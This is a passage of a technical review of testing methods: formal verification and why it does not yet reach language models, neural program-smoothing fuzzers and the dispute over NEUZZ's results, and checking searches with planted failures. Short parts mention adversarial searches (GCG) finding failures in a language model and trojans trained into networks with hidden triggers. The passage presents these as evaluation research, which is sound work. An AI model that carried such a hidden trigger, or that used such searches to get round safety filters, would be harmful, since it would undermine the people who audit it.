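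The proof's reliability also depends on the tool. Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but the running network rounds its results, so a proof with a very small margin may not hold for it. Verifiers can also have bugs. In the 2026 competition, one established tool gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a required failing input, and α,β-CROWN gave one such answer.

False proofs are harder to detect than false alarms. Anyone can check a failing input by running the network on it, but the competition doesn't yet require tools to supply a proof that another program can check. When two tools disagree, the organizers accept a claimed failure only if the input produces it. If no tool finds a failing input, an incorrect proof can go unnoticed. Some task sets therefore have known answers, and one is designed to contain failing inputs that PGD has trouble finding.

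### Why language models remain out of range

Nobody can yet verify a large language model as a whole, and size alone doesn't explain why. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, slightly fewer than VGG-16. Attention, the part of a language model that combines information from different tokens, adds another difficulty because it multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input.

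Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, explain the problem this causes for linear limits. Suppose q and k both lie between −1 and 1. Two valid upper limits for their product are 1 + q − k and 1 − q + k. At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1, but the first limit gives 3 and the second gives −1. At q = −1 and k = 1, the product is still −1, but the second limit gives 3 and the first gives −1. Liu and colleagues combine both limits using a ReLU, so that existing methods for ReLUs can choose a tighter one. This gave more precise results in most of their 1,400 tests, but the models were small sentiment classifiers. Liu and colleagues describe verification of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, as at a very early stage.

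Small errors in the limits also build up from layer to layer. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a verifier to measure how closely sparse autoencoders match GPT-2's activations when words are replaced with synonyms. Limits carried through the whole model often became too loose to be useful, so Ladner and Althoff verified each layer separately, using a region built from sampled activations. These results would combine into a proof about the whole model only if every possible output of one layer lay inside the region assumed for the next, but at layer 6 the region was about five times too small.

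Other work on GPT-2 is similarly limited. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports guarantees for individual attention layers. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes a proof, covering 1,280 chosen prompts, about a small circuit that closes quotation marks. The proof required removing the model's normalization steps and replacing some attention heads with short programs.

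A proof about all prompts must cover an enormous number of texts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier that can only query the model may have to test every text up to the permitted length in the worst case. A white-box verifier can cover many texts at once by enclosing their embeddings in a continuous region, as Ladner and Althoff do with synonyms. But the region also contains embeddings that match no token, so the verifier may report a failure that no actual text can cause.

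The competition's sentence filter avoids most of these difficulties because a separate language model first converts each sentence into numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that classifies those numbers. The proof doesn't apply to a harmful paraphrase if the language model maps it outside the verified region.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that current solvers work only for small networks, but suggests that verifying individual properties of models with billions of parameters will become feasible. Testers would still have to state each property mathematically. They could do this for a rule such as "never output this password", but nobody has an exact formula for whether a reply is harmful.

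## NEUZZ and neural program smoothing

Angora's search gets no guidance where the program's behaviour is flat. Program smoothing addresses this by searching on an approximation of the program that changes more gradually. NEUZZ uses a neural network trained on a fuzzer's runs as its approximation, while earlier researchers derived theirs from the program's code.

### Averaging a program over nearby inputs

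In 2010, Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama, in *Smooth Interpretation*, applied to programs a kind of blurring that engineers use to remove noise from images. The smoothed program's output at x is the average of the real program's outputs over random inputs near x:

P_β(x) = ∫ P(y) · N(y; x, β) dy

Here N is the normal distribution centred on x. Its standard deviation, β, determines how far the averaging reaches.

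Suppose a program's score is 1 (a crash) when x exceeds 1000 and 0 otherwise. The original score is 0 at both 800 and 900. With β = 100, the smoothed score is 0.02 at 800, 0.16 at 900 and 0.5 at 1000, so smoothing turns the jump into an S-shaped curve that a search can climb. With β = 10, the smoothed score at 900 is about 10⁻²³, and the curve there is practically flat.

A larger β makes the slope reach further, but it also blurs the program more and can move the best point. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama therefore start with a large β, find the best point, and search again from there with a smaller β.

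Isolated failures are harder to smooth. If x can be any real number and the program crashes only when x is exactly 1000, a random nearby input has no chance of being 1000, so the smoothed score is 0 everywhere. If x must be a whole number, the smoothed score with β = 100 is 0.0024 at 900 and 0.0040 at 1000, so there is a slope. But a tester who estimated the score at 900 by running the program on random neighbours would see a crash only once in about 410 runs. Most estimates based on 100 runs would be zero, and a tester who got a nonzero estimate would already have found the crash.

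### Smoothing from the code

Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama also rejected sampling, because nobody knows how to choose samples that are sure to cover the runs that matter. Their method instead carries the whole distribution of inputs through the code and splits it at each branch.

For example, suppose a program leaves x unchanged if it is positive and otherwise sets it to 0. At x = 0.5 with β = 1, about 69 percent of nearby inputs are positive, so the method continues with two parts, one with weight 0.69 centred on 0.5 and one with weight 0.31 centred on 0. The smoothed output is 0.69 × 0.5 + 0.31 × 0 = 0.345, while the exact average is about 0.70. The estimate is too low because the method leaves the first part centred on 0.5, although the positive inputs average about 1.0.

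Each branch can split every part again, so without a limit there would be one part for every path through the program. One of their test programs controlled a car's gearbox for 20 simulated seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds, which gives at least on the order of 2²⁰⁰ paths (about 10⁶⁰). They kept at most 80 parts by merging the most similar ones, but too much merging can lose the information about which gear the car is in. In another program, it brought back some of the jumps that smoothing had removed.

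The method did work on three small controllers, for a thermostat, the gearbox and a wheel with a brake. The goal was to find good settings for the controllers, not to make them fail. For the wheel, the error was 0 if it stopped within 0.00001 radians of its target and 10 otherwise. An ordinary search got stuck where the error stayed at 10, while a search on the smoothed error found settings that brought the wheel to its target. From one starting point, though, the gearbox search found a better solution without smoothing.

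These searches used the Nelder–Mead method, which compares the scores of a small group of points and moves the group toward better ones without using gradients. In *Smoothing a Program Soundly and Robustly* (2011), Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama described a version of smoothing with a guaranteed limit on how steep the smoothed program can be, which suits gradient methods better. They also noted that exact smoothing is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can do it for every program.

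Dongdong She and colleagues considered this kind of analysis too slow for large programs because it has the same problems as symbolic execution. NEUZZ avoids these problems by learning only from inputs and the edges they cover.

### Training the surrogate

NEUZZ starts by running AFL for an hour on one processor core, which produces about 2,000 inputs on average. It uses five sixths of them to train the network and the rest to check it. It leaves out files larger than 10 kilobytes, about a tenth of the total, and pads shorter ones with zero bytes so that all inputs have the same length.

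AFL's edge map has 65,536 entries, which NEUZZ reduces to about 4,000 output labels for the network, on average. It drops every edge that no training input took and merges edges that always occur together. If edges A and B both occur in the first and third inputs and in no others, they share one label because nothing in the data distinguishes them. NEUZZ repeats the merging before each retraining, so A and B get separate labels once some input takes only one of them.

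The network has a single hidden layer, with 4,096 units in the version She and colleagues preferred. Each output is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates whether the input covers a particular edge. Training minimizes the binary cross-entropy:

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log fᵢ(x) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − fᵢ(x))]

Here n is the number of labels, yᵢ is 1 if input x covers edge i and 0 if it doesn't, and fᵢ(x) is the network's estimate of yᵢ. Suppose there are two edges and the input covers only the first. If the network's estimates are 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is −(ln 0.9 + ln 0.8)/2, or about 0.16.

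Training takes less than two minutes on a graphics processor, and the network's predictions are about 95 percent accurate on average. But with 10,000-byte inputs and 4,000 labels, the network has about 57 million weights and is trained on fewer than 2,000 inputs. Many different sets of weights would fit those inputs equally well, and their gradients may differ.

### From a gradient to a million inputs

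To mutate a seed, NEUZZ picks one output i and computes

G = ∂fᵢ(x)/∂x

This gradient has one entry for each byte of the seed. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Rank the bytes by the absolute size of their gradient entries and select the top few.
2. Move each selected byte by 1 in the direction of its gradient's sign, and save the result as a new input. Starting from the seed again, move each byte by 2, then by 3, and so on up to 255. A byte that reaches 0 or 255 stays there.
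3. Do the same in the opposite direction.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 with more bytes. The number grows exponentially, and She and colleagues used ten rounds.
5. Run the real program on all the new inputs, and keep those that cover new edges.

The ten rounds produce about 5,100 inputs from one gradient (10 × 2 × 255), although She and colleagues report 5,120. NEUZZ does this for 100 randomly chosen outputs and two seeds each, producing about a million inputs before it retrains the network.

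NEUZZ uses the gradient's size only to choose which bytes to change, and its sign only to choose the direction in which to start, as in the fast gradient sign method for images. To decide how far to move a byte, it tries every distance and runs the program to see which values make it do something new. It does ten times as many runs per gradient as a default GCG step.

For a single byte, even the sign doesn't affect which values NEUZZ tests, because the two directions together cover all 256. The relative signs matter when several bytes move together. Suppose NEUZZ selects two bytes with values 100 and 40 and gradient signs plus and minus. It tries (101, 39), (102, 38) and so on until (255, 0), then returns to the seed and tries (99, 41), (98, 42) and so on until (0, 255). That is 370 of the 65,536 possible pairs. If the signs were equal, it would try (101, 41) and (99, 39) instead. NEUZZ will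 therefore usually miss a failure that requires both bytes to have particular values.

Trying all values also helps NEUZZ find bugs. The network predicts only which edges an input covers, so NEUZZ has to run the program to detect them. In ELF, the file format Linux uses for programs, one field gives the number of sections in the file. When NEUZZ set this field to 0, the `readelf` utility crashed because it tried to use a table it had never loaded. In a JPEG library, NEUZZ raised a value that should be between 1 and 4, which made the library request too much memory.

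Inputs that cover new edges then go into the training data. A network trained only on new inputs might forget what it learned from old ones, but keeping every old input would make training increasingly slow. NEUZZ therefore keeps only the old inputs that covered something new when they first appeared, so training takes several minutes even after 50 rounds.

### Reaching an edge the network has never seen

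She and colleagues describe the randomly chosen outputs as unexplored edges. But NEUZZ has dropped every edge that no training input took, so the network has no output, and therefore no gradient, for an unexplored edge. Wu, Jiang and colleagues give a clearer account in *Evaluating and Improving Neural Program-Smoothing-based Fuzzing*. The gradient for a known edge points to the bytes that decide whether the program takes it. Changing those bytes may send the program down a sibling edge, the other way out of the same condition.

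The method can work only if the training data shows that those bytes matter. Suppose a program tests whether byte 5 exceeds 100, and it never does in any training input that reaches the test. All of those inputs take the "no" edge whatever the value of byte 5, so the data shows no link between the byte and the edge. NEUZZ may still choose byte 5 if it affects other branches. In their conference slides, She and colleagues rely on this, assuming that a few critical parts of an input affect most branches.

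The main example in the NEUZZ paper avoids the difficulty. A program reads two numbers, a and b, computes 3^(a+b), and takes one of three branches depending on the result. The branch with the bug requires a result between 1 and 2, so a + b must be between 0 and about 0.63. AFL has already reached the branches on either side but not this one.

The network learns from those two branches and replaces the sudden change between them with a slope. Since the result depends only on the sum of a and b, the slope in a should have the same sign as the slope in b. Suppose the search starts at a = 2 and b = 1, where the result is 27, and lowers both numbers by 0.1 per step. After 12 steps, the sum is 0.6 and the result is about 1.93, which triggers the bug. With steps of 0.5, the sum would go from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0, and the search would miss the bug.

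This is a favourable case for NEUZZ because the missing branch lies exactly where the network predicts a change from one known branch to the other. The bug is also easier to find by random mutation than She and colleagues suggest. A fuzzer that drew a and b uniformly between −100 and 100 would hit it about once in 320 attempts.

### The original results

She and colleagues tested NEUZZ on ten programs that read ELF, PDF, XML, JPEG, font and ZIP files. Every fuzzer started from inputs produced by the same one-hour AFL run and then had 24 hours. NEUZZ found 60 bugs, AFL found 29, and the other fuzzers found between 7 and 27 each. Most of NEUZZ's lead came from two utilities, `readelf` and `strip`, in which it found 36 bugs and AFL found 11. No fuzzer found any bugs in four of the ten programs.

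The paper's main claim is that NEUZZ achieves three times as much edge coverage as other fuzzers. Over the ten programs, NEUZZ covered 24,317 new edges and AFL covered 9,123, a ratio of 2.7. The ratio ranged from almost exactly 1 on the compression library zlib to nearly 11 on the JPEG library. These counts exclude edges that the first hour of AFL had already covered. With those included, NEUZZ's total is only about 28 percent higher than AFL's.

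NEUZZ also needed a graphics processor to train its network quickly. Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller (2023) later failed to reproduce NEUZZ's reported advantage, but She and colleagues attribute this to errors in the 2023 study. The next section examines the dispute.

A smaller experiment gives some indication of where the original gains came from. She and colleagues counted the new edges after a million mutations with different models:

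| Program | AFL | Linear model | Neural network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| readelf | 213 | 1,723 | 1,800 | 2,020 |
| libjpeg | 28 | 63 | 89 | 159 |
| libxml | 19 | 117 | 256 | 297 |
| mupdf | 32 | 93 | 260 | 329 |

A linear model ranks the bytes for a given edge the same way for every seed. On `readelf`, this fixed ranking did almost as well as the neural network and eight times as well as AFL. Most of the gain there evidently came from changing the right part of the file, such as its header, rather than from modeling nonlinear effects. The neural network made more difference on the XML and PDF programs, where it more than doubled the linear model's result. Larger networks, with three hidden layers or 8,192 units per layer, usually covered fewer edges, perhaps because they overfitted the small training set.

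### One gradient and a local search on LAVA-M

Each bug in LAVA-M, the four utilities on which Chen and Chen tested Angora, requires a particular four-byte value to trigger it. A network trained on edge coverage is unlikely to learn that value because almost no training input contains it. Dongdong She and colleagues therefore changed the procedure.

They first modified the programs to reveal when individual bytes of a comparison match. After running AFL for an hour, they trained the network and used its gradient to find the byte that affects the first part of the comparison. NEUZZ then tried all 256 values at each of the four neighbouring positions in turn, as with the split comparisons in the section on mutation. This took at most 1,024 runs per bug.

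| Program | Listed bugs | AFL with laf-intel | Angora | NEUZZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base64 | 44 | 42 | 48 | 48 |
| md5sum | 57 | 49 | 57 | 60 |
| uniq | 28 | 24 | 29 | 29 |
| who | 2,136 | 17 | 1,541 | 1,582 |

The tool laf-intel also splits comparisons into bytes, but AFL then has to find the right positions without a gradient. Laf-intel still found most of the bugs in the three programs with few bugs, so much of NEUZZ's success on them probably came from the splitting. On `who`, knowing the right positions seems to have mattered much more. Angora finds them with taint tracking and did almost as well as NEUZZ. The three extra bugs in `md5sum` are weak evidence for the neural network, because She and colleagues took Angora's results from its own paper and had shortened the seed to a single line, which they say helped a great deal.

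They made the same kind of change to the programs for a test on 50 binaries from a hacking competition, with six hours for each. NEUZZ found bugs in 31 of them, Driller in 25 and AFL in 21.

### MTFuzz

*MTFuzz* (She, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) trains one network on three tasks to learn more from the same runs. The first is NEUZZ's task of predicting which edges an input takes. The second also gives partial credit for getting close to an edge. Its label is 1 if the input takes the edge, 0.5 if it takes only an edge leading directly to it, and 0 otherwise. This resembles the approach level in search-based testing. The third task predicts each edge together with the chain of function calls that led to it, so the same edge counts separately when the program reaches it through different chains.

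All three tasks share a series of layers that compress the input into 512 numbers. MTFuzz ranks the input bytes by how strongly they affect these numbers, instead of choosing a particular edge:

S(byte i) = Σⱼ |∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ|

Here zⱼ is one of the 512 numbers. The absolute values prevent opposite effects from cancelling. If a byte raises one of the numbers at a rate of 0.3 and lowers another at the same rate, it scores 0.6 instead of 0. MTFuzz selects the 1,024 bytes with the highest scores and tries values from 0 to 255 in those positions.

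MTFuzz also gives more weight to rare edges. If only 10 of 2,000 inputs cover an edge, a network that always predicts "not covered" is right 99.5 percent of the time. MTFuzz therefore multiplies the loss for a missed edge by the ratio of inputs that don't cover it to inputs that do, which is 199 here. On average, this raised the share of covered edges that the network recognized from 75 to 90 percent. The F1 score, which also accounts for false alarms, rose only from 70 to 72 percent. The network's overall accuracy was about 95 percent, the same as NEUZZ's, so accuracy is a poor measure of how well such a network predicts rare edges.

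When choosing inputs for retraining, MTFuzz keeps those that reached new edges and adds at least one for each of the rarest known edges. This selection method seems to have mattered more than the extra training tasks. In one-hour tests on ten programs, the full system covered 9,646 edges, compared with 7,873 for a version trained only on ordinary edge coverage and 5,786 for one that chose its retraining inputs at random. Adding only one of the two extra tasks sometimes lowered coverage. On the JPEG library, adding only the function-call task lowered it from 190 to 135 edges, while adding both raised it to 223.

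In the 24-hour tests, MTFuzz found 71 bugs, NEUZZ 60 and Angora 58. MTFuzz also copies required values from comparisons into the input, much as Redqueen does, and its designers credit this for the 1,833 bugs it found in LAVA-M's `who`. Wu and colleagues describe another part of MTFuzz's code, called Crack, that uses no gradient. Crack changes one byte at a time and checks whether the variables in an untaken branch change too. If they do, it tries the byte's other values. The difference in bug counts between MTFuzz and NEUZZ therefore doesn't measure the benefit of a better gradient.

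### PreFuzz

Wu and colleagues designed PreFuzz to fix two weaknesses they saw in NEUZZ and MTFuzz. One is that both fuzzers choose edges at random. If a fuzzer has already taken both branches of a condition, changing the bytes that control it will probably reveal nothing new. In a small program, this soon becomes true of many conditions. PreFuzz therefore concentrates on known edges that could still lead to unexplored ones. This reduced the average number of candidate edges in each round from 1,230 to 935.

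The other weakness is that NEUZZ changes bytes in a fixed order and fixed groups. A condition may depend on two bytes in different groups, or on a combination of values that NEUZZ misses because it moves through them in a straight line. Wu and colleagues found that AFL's random havoc stage discovered new edges almost nine times as fast as NEUZZ. PreFuzz adds a similar random stage after the usual mutations but uses the gradient to guide its choice of bytes.

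PreFuzz still trains a neural network to obtain gradients, but Wu and colleagues question whether this is necessary. NEUZZ and PreFuzz use the network to link bytes to edges that inputs have already covered, which doesn't require predicting the behaviour of new inputs. Wu and colleagues suggest looking for a simpler way to make that link.

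## Whether neural program smoothing beats ordinary fuzzing

NEUZZ's designers tested it themselves on ten programs and reported that it beat AFL. Two other teams have since tested it on more programs. One found a modest average gain over AFL that varied greatly between programs, and the other found that AFL usually did better. NEUZZ's designers replied that bugs in the second team's setup had caused NEUZZ's poor results.

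### NEUZZ on 28 programs

Wu and colleagues tested NEUZZ and MTFuzz on nine of the original ten programs, leaving out zlib because they could not get it to run, and on 19 others that fuzzing researchers often used in 2020. As in the original procedure, they ran AFL for an hour, then ran each fuzzer for 24 hours and counted only the edges that AFL had not reached in that first hour. They averaged the results over five runs.

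NEUZZ covered 10.5 percent more edges than AFL on average, and MTFuzz 8.9 percent more. NEUZZ's results ranged from 31.2 percent fewer edges than AFL on `jhead`, a tool for JPEG files, to 180.5 percent more on `readelf`. It beat AFL on all nine of the original programs but on only 10 of the 19 new ones.

An average gain of 10.5 percent is far below the threefold advantage in the NEUZZ paper, and part of the difference comes from how the two teams counted edges. The NEUZZ paper counted bytes in AFL's record of a run. Wu and colleagues preferred AFL's own counting tool because the older count does not match the rule the fuzzers use to recognize new behaviour. They published both counts for every program. Adding these up by group gives the following ratios of NEUZZ's edges to AFL's:

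| Programs | AFL's counting tool | Count used in the NEUZZ paper |
|---|---|---|
| Nine from the NEUZZ paper | 1.67 | 2.80 |
| libsass | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| The other 18 new programs | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| All 28 | 1.11 | 1.35 |

On the original programs, with the original count, the ratio is almost the same as the 2.7 in the NEUZZ paper. Wu and colleagues therefore reproduced the original result, but it did not hold for other programs. The nine original programs were also less varied than they might appear, since five read ELF files and come from the same package, GNU binutils.

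The overall average depends heavily on libsass, which processes style sheets for websites and accounts for more than a third of all the edges AFL covered. Without it, NEUZZ's average gain would be 26 percent. Wu and colleagues also found that the gain tended to be larger on programs with more lines of code.

### How much the gradient contributed

Wu and colleagues tested whether the gradient picks useful bytes by reversing NEUZZ's ranking, so that it concentrated on the bytes with the smallest gradients. Normal NEUZZ covered 8.1 percent more edges than the reversed version, so the ranking carries some information. But the reversed version covered 2.3 percent more edges than AFL, and it beat normal NEUZZ on five programs.

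Those five included libxml and mupdf, the XML and PDF programs on which the neural network had most clearly outperformed a linear model in the NEUZZ paper. A random ranking would have been a better control because it only removes the guidance, while a reversed ranking steers the search away from useful bytes.

The gradient seems to have mattered even less in MTFuzz. When Wu and colleagues switched off Crack, the part that looks for important bytes without a gradient, MTFuzz's lead over AFL fell from 8.9 to 1.9 percent. They also tried replacing NEUZZ's simple network with a convolutional one and two recurrent ones, which are designed to pick up patterns in sequences, but average coverage rose by only 1.2 to 3.3 percent.

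Their own fuzzer, PreFuzz, covered 43.1 percent more edges than NEUZZ and 58 percent more than AFL. Most of the improvement over NEUZZ came from adding random mutations, which alone raised the average from 22,395 edges to 28,636. Choosing edges more carefully raised it to 32,042. PreFuzz's random stage found new edges 62 percent faster than AFL's havoc stage. Using the gradient to choose bytes may have helped, but the stage also started from better seeds, which PreFuzz's earlier stages had found.

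AFL was a weak baseline in these tests. Its havoc stage found about 23 times as many new edges per second as its deterministic stage, yet the average rates imply that AFL spent only about 6 percent of its time on havoc. Another fuzzer could beat AFL by using its time better, even without a gradient, so a comparison with a stronger conventional fuzzer, such as AFL++, is more informative.

### Thirty repetitions on 23 programs

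To make that comparison, Nicolae and colleagues built MLFuzz, a test platform that gives fuzzers access to graphics processors, and ran six fuzzers on 23 programs. Each fuzzer ran on each program 30 times for 24 hours each time, a total of 690 days of running time per fuzzer.

Three of the six used neural program smoothing: NEUZZ, PreFuzz and Neuzz++, a new implementation that Nicolae and colleagues built on AFL++. The other three were AFL, AFL++ and Havoc_MAB, a variant of AFL that learns which random mutations are most productive. These are some of the average edge counts:

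| Program | AFL | AFL++ | NEUZZ | Neuzz++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| curl | 13,002 | 13,398 | 8,999 | 11,260 |
| freetype2 | 10,722 | 11,090 | 8,569 | 10,960 |
| harfbuzz | 12,056 | 11,887 | 10,672 | 11,654 |
| libjpeg | 2,685 | 3,058 | 2,647 | 2,892 |
| libxml2 | 4,857 | 9,155 | 4,895 | 7,306 |
| openh264 | 13,381 | 15,234 | 14,135 | 15,126 |

AFL covered more edges than NEUZZ on 20 of the 23 programs. On two of the other three, libxml2 and libarchive, NEUZZ led by under 1 percent, much less than the variation between runs. NEUZZ had a clear lead only on the video library openh264, where it covered 5.6 percent more edges.

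AFL++ did best overall. It covered more code than Neuzz++ on at least 12 programs, usually by 6 percent or less, although the gap was 19 percent on curl and 25 percent on libxml2. The neural fuzzers did worse even with the additional graphics processor they needed.

On libxml2, whether neural program smoothing seems to beat ordinary fuzzing depends on which fuzzer it is compared with. Neuzz++ covered 50 percent more edges than AFL, but AFL++, which Neuzz++ is built on, covered 88 percent more than AFL without using a neural network.

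Some of these results conflict with the earlier tests by Wu and colleagues, in which NEUZZ beat AFL by 34 percent on harfbuzz, 96 percent on libjpeg and 56 percent on libxml. In the 2023 tests, NEUZZ was 11 percent behind AFL on harfbuzz, 1 percent behind on libjpeg and 1 percent ahead on libxml2. Wu and colleagues left out the edges from the first hour, which makes percentage differences larger but doesn't explain why AFL came out ahead on harfbuzz in 2023. The two teams also used different versions of the programs and ran them differently.

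### What the network had learned

Nicolae and colleagues then examined the network inside Neuzz++ and found that it predicted nearly the same coverage for every input. Its precision (the share of its "covered" predictions that were correct) and recall (the share of covered edges it identified) were also low.

Precision and recall can be low even if most of the network's predictions are right. Suppose 100 of 2,000 inputs cover a certain edge. The network predicts that 40 inputs cover it, and is right about 10 of them. Its precision is 25 percent and its recall is 10 percent. But it makes only 120 mistakes (30 false alarms and 90 missed inputs), so its accuracy is 94 percent. So the network in the NEUZZ paper could have an accuracy of about 95 percent and still have learned little about which inputs cover which edges.

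Neuzz++ needs the network to capture those differences. If the prediction for an edge hardly changes from one input to another, the network has probably not learned which bytes decide whether the program takes that edge. The gradient still ranks the bytes, because some of its entries will be larger than others, but the ranking may be mostly arbitrary.

However, predictions may not always be this poor. The MTFuzz paper reported an average recall of 75 percent for a network trained without extra weight on rare edges. The two teams used different programs and training data, and either could explain the difference. Wu and colleagues also found in their reversal test that NEUZZ's ranking was better than the reversed ranking, at least on their programs.

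Nicolae and colleagues also object that the network has no labels for edges that no training input has reached, a limit that better training would not remove. NEUZZ therefore cannot search for a particular unexplored edge, but it can still reach new edges indirectly by changing the bytes that seem to control known ones. Experiments have given conflicting results on how often this works.

### The rebuttal

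In September 2024, Dongdong She and four co-authors published a reply that calls the main conclusion of the 2023 study entirely wrong. She and colleagues describe four errors in how the study ran NEUZZ:

- Persistent mode was not switched on for NEUZZ because of a bug in how the code initialized it. NEUZZ would then have had to restart the program for every input, and could have tested far fewer inputs in the same time.
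- NEUZZ's Python module crashed. This module trains the network and computes the gradients, so NEUZZ cannot get new guidance without it.
- The training data came from mixed seeds, so the network did not learn from the inputs it was supposed to.
- The final count ignored one of NEUZZ's output folders, and with it any edges that only the inputs in that folder covered.

They also argue that the training data was noisy and that the 2023 study did not clean it enough. Cleaning can matter a great deal to NEUZZ, which pads every input to the same length. If one 100-kilobyte file remained in a set where the next largest was 10 kilobytes, NEUZZ would pad every input to 100 kilobytes instead of 10. The first layer of the network would then need ten times as many weights, with the same number of training examples.

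If these descriptions are right, each error could have lowered NEUZZ's score, and the 2023 results for NEUZZ are weak evidence about the method. Nicolae and colleagues do not appear to have published a response, and no independent team appears to have confirmed or refuted the errors.

### The persistent-mode results

One set of results in the 2023 paper seems to contradict the rebuttal. Nicolae and colleagues compared fuzzers with persistent mode on and off. NEUZZ's coverage fell when they turned the mode off, which should have been impossible if it had never been on.

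The two claims may be compatible, because each NEUZZ run starts with the hour of ordinary AFL. If persistent mode worked for AFL but not for NEUZZ, turning it off would slow AFL during that hour and lower the final total, even though NEUZZ's own stage would run as fast as before.

The edge counts fit this explanation. After the hour of AFL, NEUZZ added an average of 161 edges on harfbuzz, 4 on libjpeg, none on the database SQLite and 5 on woff2, a library for web fonts. Almost all the coverage on these programs came from AFL, so most of the loss probably came from AFL too. The table is therefore not good evidence against the bug, though the edge counts don't prove that the bug existed.

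NEUZZ also added strikingly little in the remaining 23 hours. The method could be weak, but it is also possible that the neural network crashed or that the researchers did not count all of the fuzzer's output. Logs from the original runs could help settle this by showing how many inputs NEUZZ tested per second and whether it kept receiving new gradients.

### What the rerun settles

She and her colleagues corrected the errors and ran NEUZZ and AFL five times each on four programs. NEUZZ covered more edges than AFL on all four, by 2 to 34 percent. The largest gain was on the font library freetype, where NEUZZ covered 8,267 edges and AFL covered 6,157.

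This is evidence that a working copy of NEUZZ can beat AFL on some of the programs commonly used to compare fuzzers. It also weakens the claim that NEUZZ's original advantage came entirely from its choice of programs. But the gains are far smaller than the threefold gain originally claimed, and four programs are a small sample of the 23 in the 2023 study.

Five runs are probably enough to establish the gap on freetype, where the standard deviation in the 2023 study was about 1 percent of the average for AFL and 3 percent for NEUZZ. A gap of 2 percent is much less certain, especially on curl, where AFL's standard deviation was 8 percent.

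On freetype, though, NEUZZ covered 8,267 edges, close to its 8,569 in 2023, while AFL covered 6,157, far below its earlier 10,722. If both teams tested the same version in the same way, NEUZZ moved ahead because AFL did worse, not because the corrections helped NEUZZ. Different seeds, running times or ways of counting edges could also explain the change, so we can't tell from the totals alone which comparison was fairer.

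The rerun did not include AFL++. On freetype, AFL++ had covered only 3 percent more than AFL in the 2023 study, so a 34 percent gain over AFL might well be a gain over AFL++ too, but a 2 percent gain might not be. On a program like libxml2, even a 34 percent gain over AFL would leave NEUZZ far behind AFL++. She and colleagues therefore have not shown that NEUZZ beats the best ordinary fuzzers, which is what a tester choosing a tool most needs to know.

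She and colleagues also do not discuss Neuzz++. Because it is a separate implementation, bugs in how the study ran NEUZZ would not automatically affect it. Its training data might have had similar problems, but they do not show this. Until someone does, the results for Neuzz++ remain the best evidence that adding neural program smoothing to a modern fuzzer does not improve coverage.

That evidence is also limited, because Nicolae and colleagues diagnosed the network in Neuzz++, which may be a poor implementation of the idea. That network's low precision and recall don't prove that a properly trained NEUZZ has the same weakness. But the argument about missing labels applies to both, and She and colleagues don't answer it.

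A better test would add gradient-guided mutations to AFL++ and compare the result with ordinary AFL++ and with a version that picks the bytes randomly instead of by gradient. Both teams could check the code beforehand. For now, AFL++ is the safer choice because it performed best in the largest comparison and doesn't need a graphics processor or a training stage.

### Newer gradient-guided fuzzers

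Later work has not settled the dispute. *Leveraging activation and optimisation layers as dynamic strategies* (Bamohabbat Chafjiri, Legg and colleagues, 2025) introduced LMTFuzz, a modified version of MTFuzz. LMTFuzz replaces the network's ReLUs with "leaky" ReLUs, which let a small fraction of a negative input through. Ordinary ReLUs have a gradient of zero for negative inputs and can therefore stop learning. The paper also tests a different training algorithm and a new way of choosing which layer to use for the gradients.

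On six programs, these changes raised edge coverage by up to 23.8 percent and the number of distinct bugs found by up to 2.66 times. But Bamohabbat Chafjiri and colleagues compared LMTFuzz only with MTFuzz, which they consider a strong baseline because it had outperformed NEUZZ, Angora and AFL in its original tests. Wu and colleagues had found that MTFuzz did worse than NEUZZ on 17 of 28 programs and worse than AFL on 11. A fuzzer that improves on MTFuzz may therefore still do worse than AFL, and probably worse than AFL++.

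While working on LMTFuzz, Bamohabbat Chafjiri and colleagues found a mistake in MTFuzz's published code. In some rounds, MTFuzz was supposed to choose edges and seeds uniformly at random, but the code did this only if dividing a number by 2 left a remainder of 3, which is impossible. Correcting the mistake made little difference to edge coverage on `readelf`, the only program on which they compared the two versions. An error in a fuzzer's code can go unnoticed because the fuzzer still runs and finds new edges.

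*Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey of testing methods, still describes NEUZZ's improvements over AFL as substantial, and its account of NEUZZ mentions neither the 2023 study nor the rebuttal.

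## Judging a search that finds no failure

A search may find no failures because the system is sound or because the search is poor. On a compressed copy of Llama-3-8B, for example, GCG found no failures, but the diffusion search found many. Gradient masking can keep an image attack from finding failures, and a fuzzer can run for its full 24 hours even after its neural network has crashed.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that an optimizer can miss a behaviour because it changes the wrong part of the input or gets stuck at a local optimum. It can also find failures so rare that they would never come up in practice. Anyone judging a search that found no failure should therefore ask whether the same search can find planted failures, and how likely any remaining failures are to occur.

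### Planted failures

To test a search, someone plants failures in a system and counts how many the search finds. The person running the search shouldn't know what the planted failures are, and the settings and budget should match those of the real test. If the search finds only 2 of 20 planted failures, then finding none in the real system means little. If it finds 18, it would probably have found most failures of the same sort in the real system.

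This test suits programs because an injected bug is at a known place in the code, so a crash there counts as finding it. The usual objection is that injected bugs are unlike natural ones. AFL found almost none of the bugs in LAVA-M, which are all triggered by particular input values, but it found bugs in ordinary programs. A LAVA-M score, high or low, is therefore weak evidence of how well a search finds bugs that arise in other ways.

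Testers can instead put back real bugs that developers have fixed. Those are more natural, but somebody has already found them, so they are probably easier to find than the bugs that remain.

The same objection applies to neural networks. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* describes a contest based on trojans, which are hidden behaviours trained into a network and set off by a particular trigger. The organizers know the triggers, so they can check whether an answer is right. They concede that real flaws may not resemble trojans and call the test "a basic sanity check".

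### The Trojan Detection Challenge

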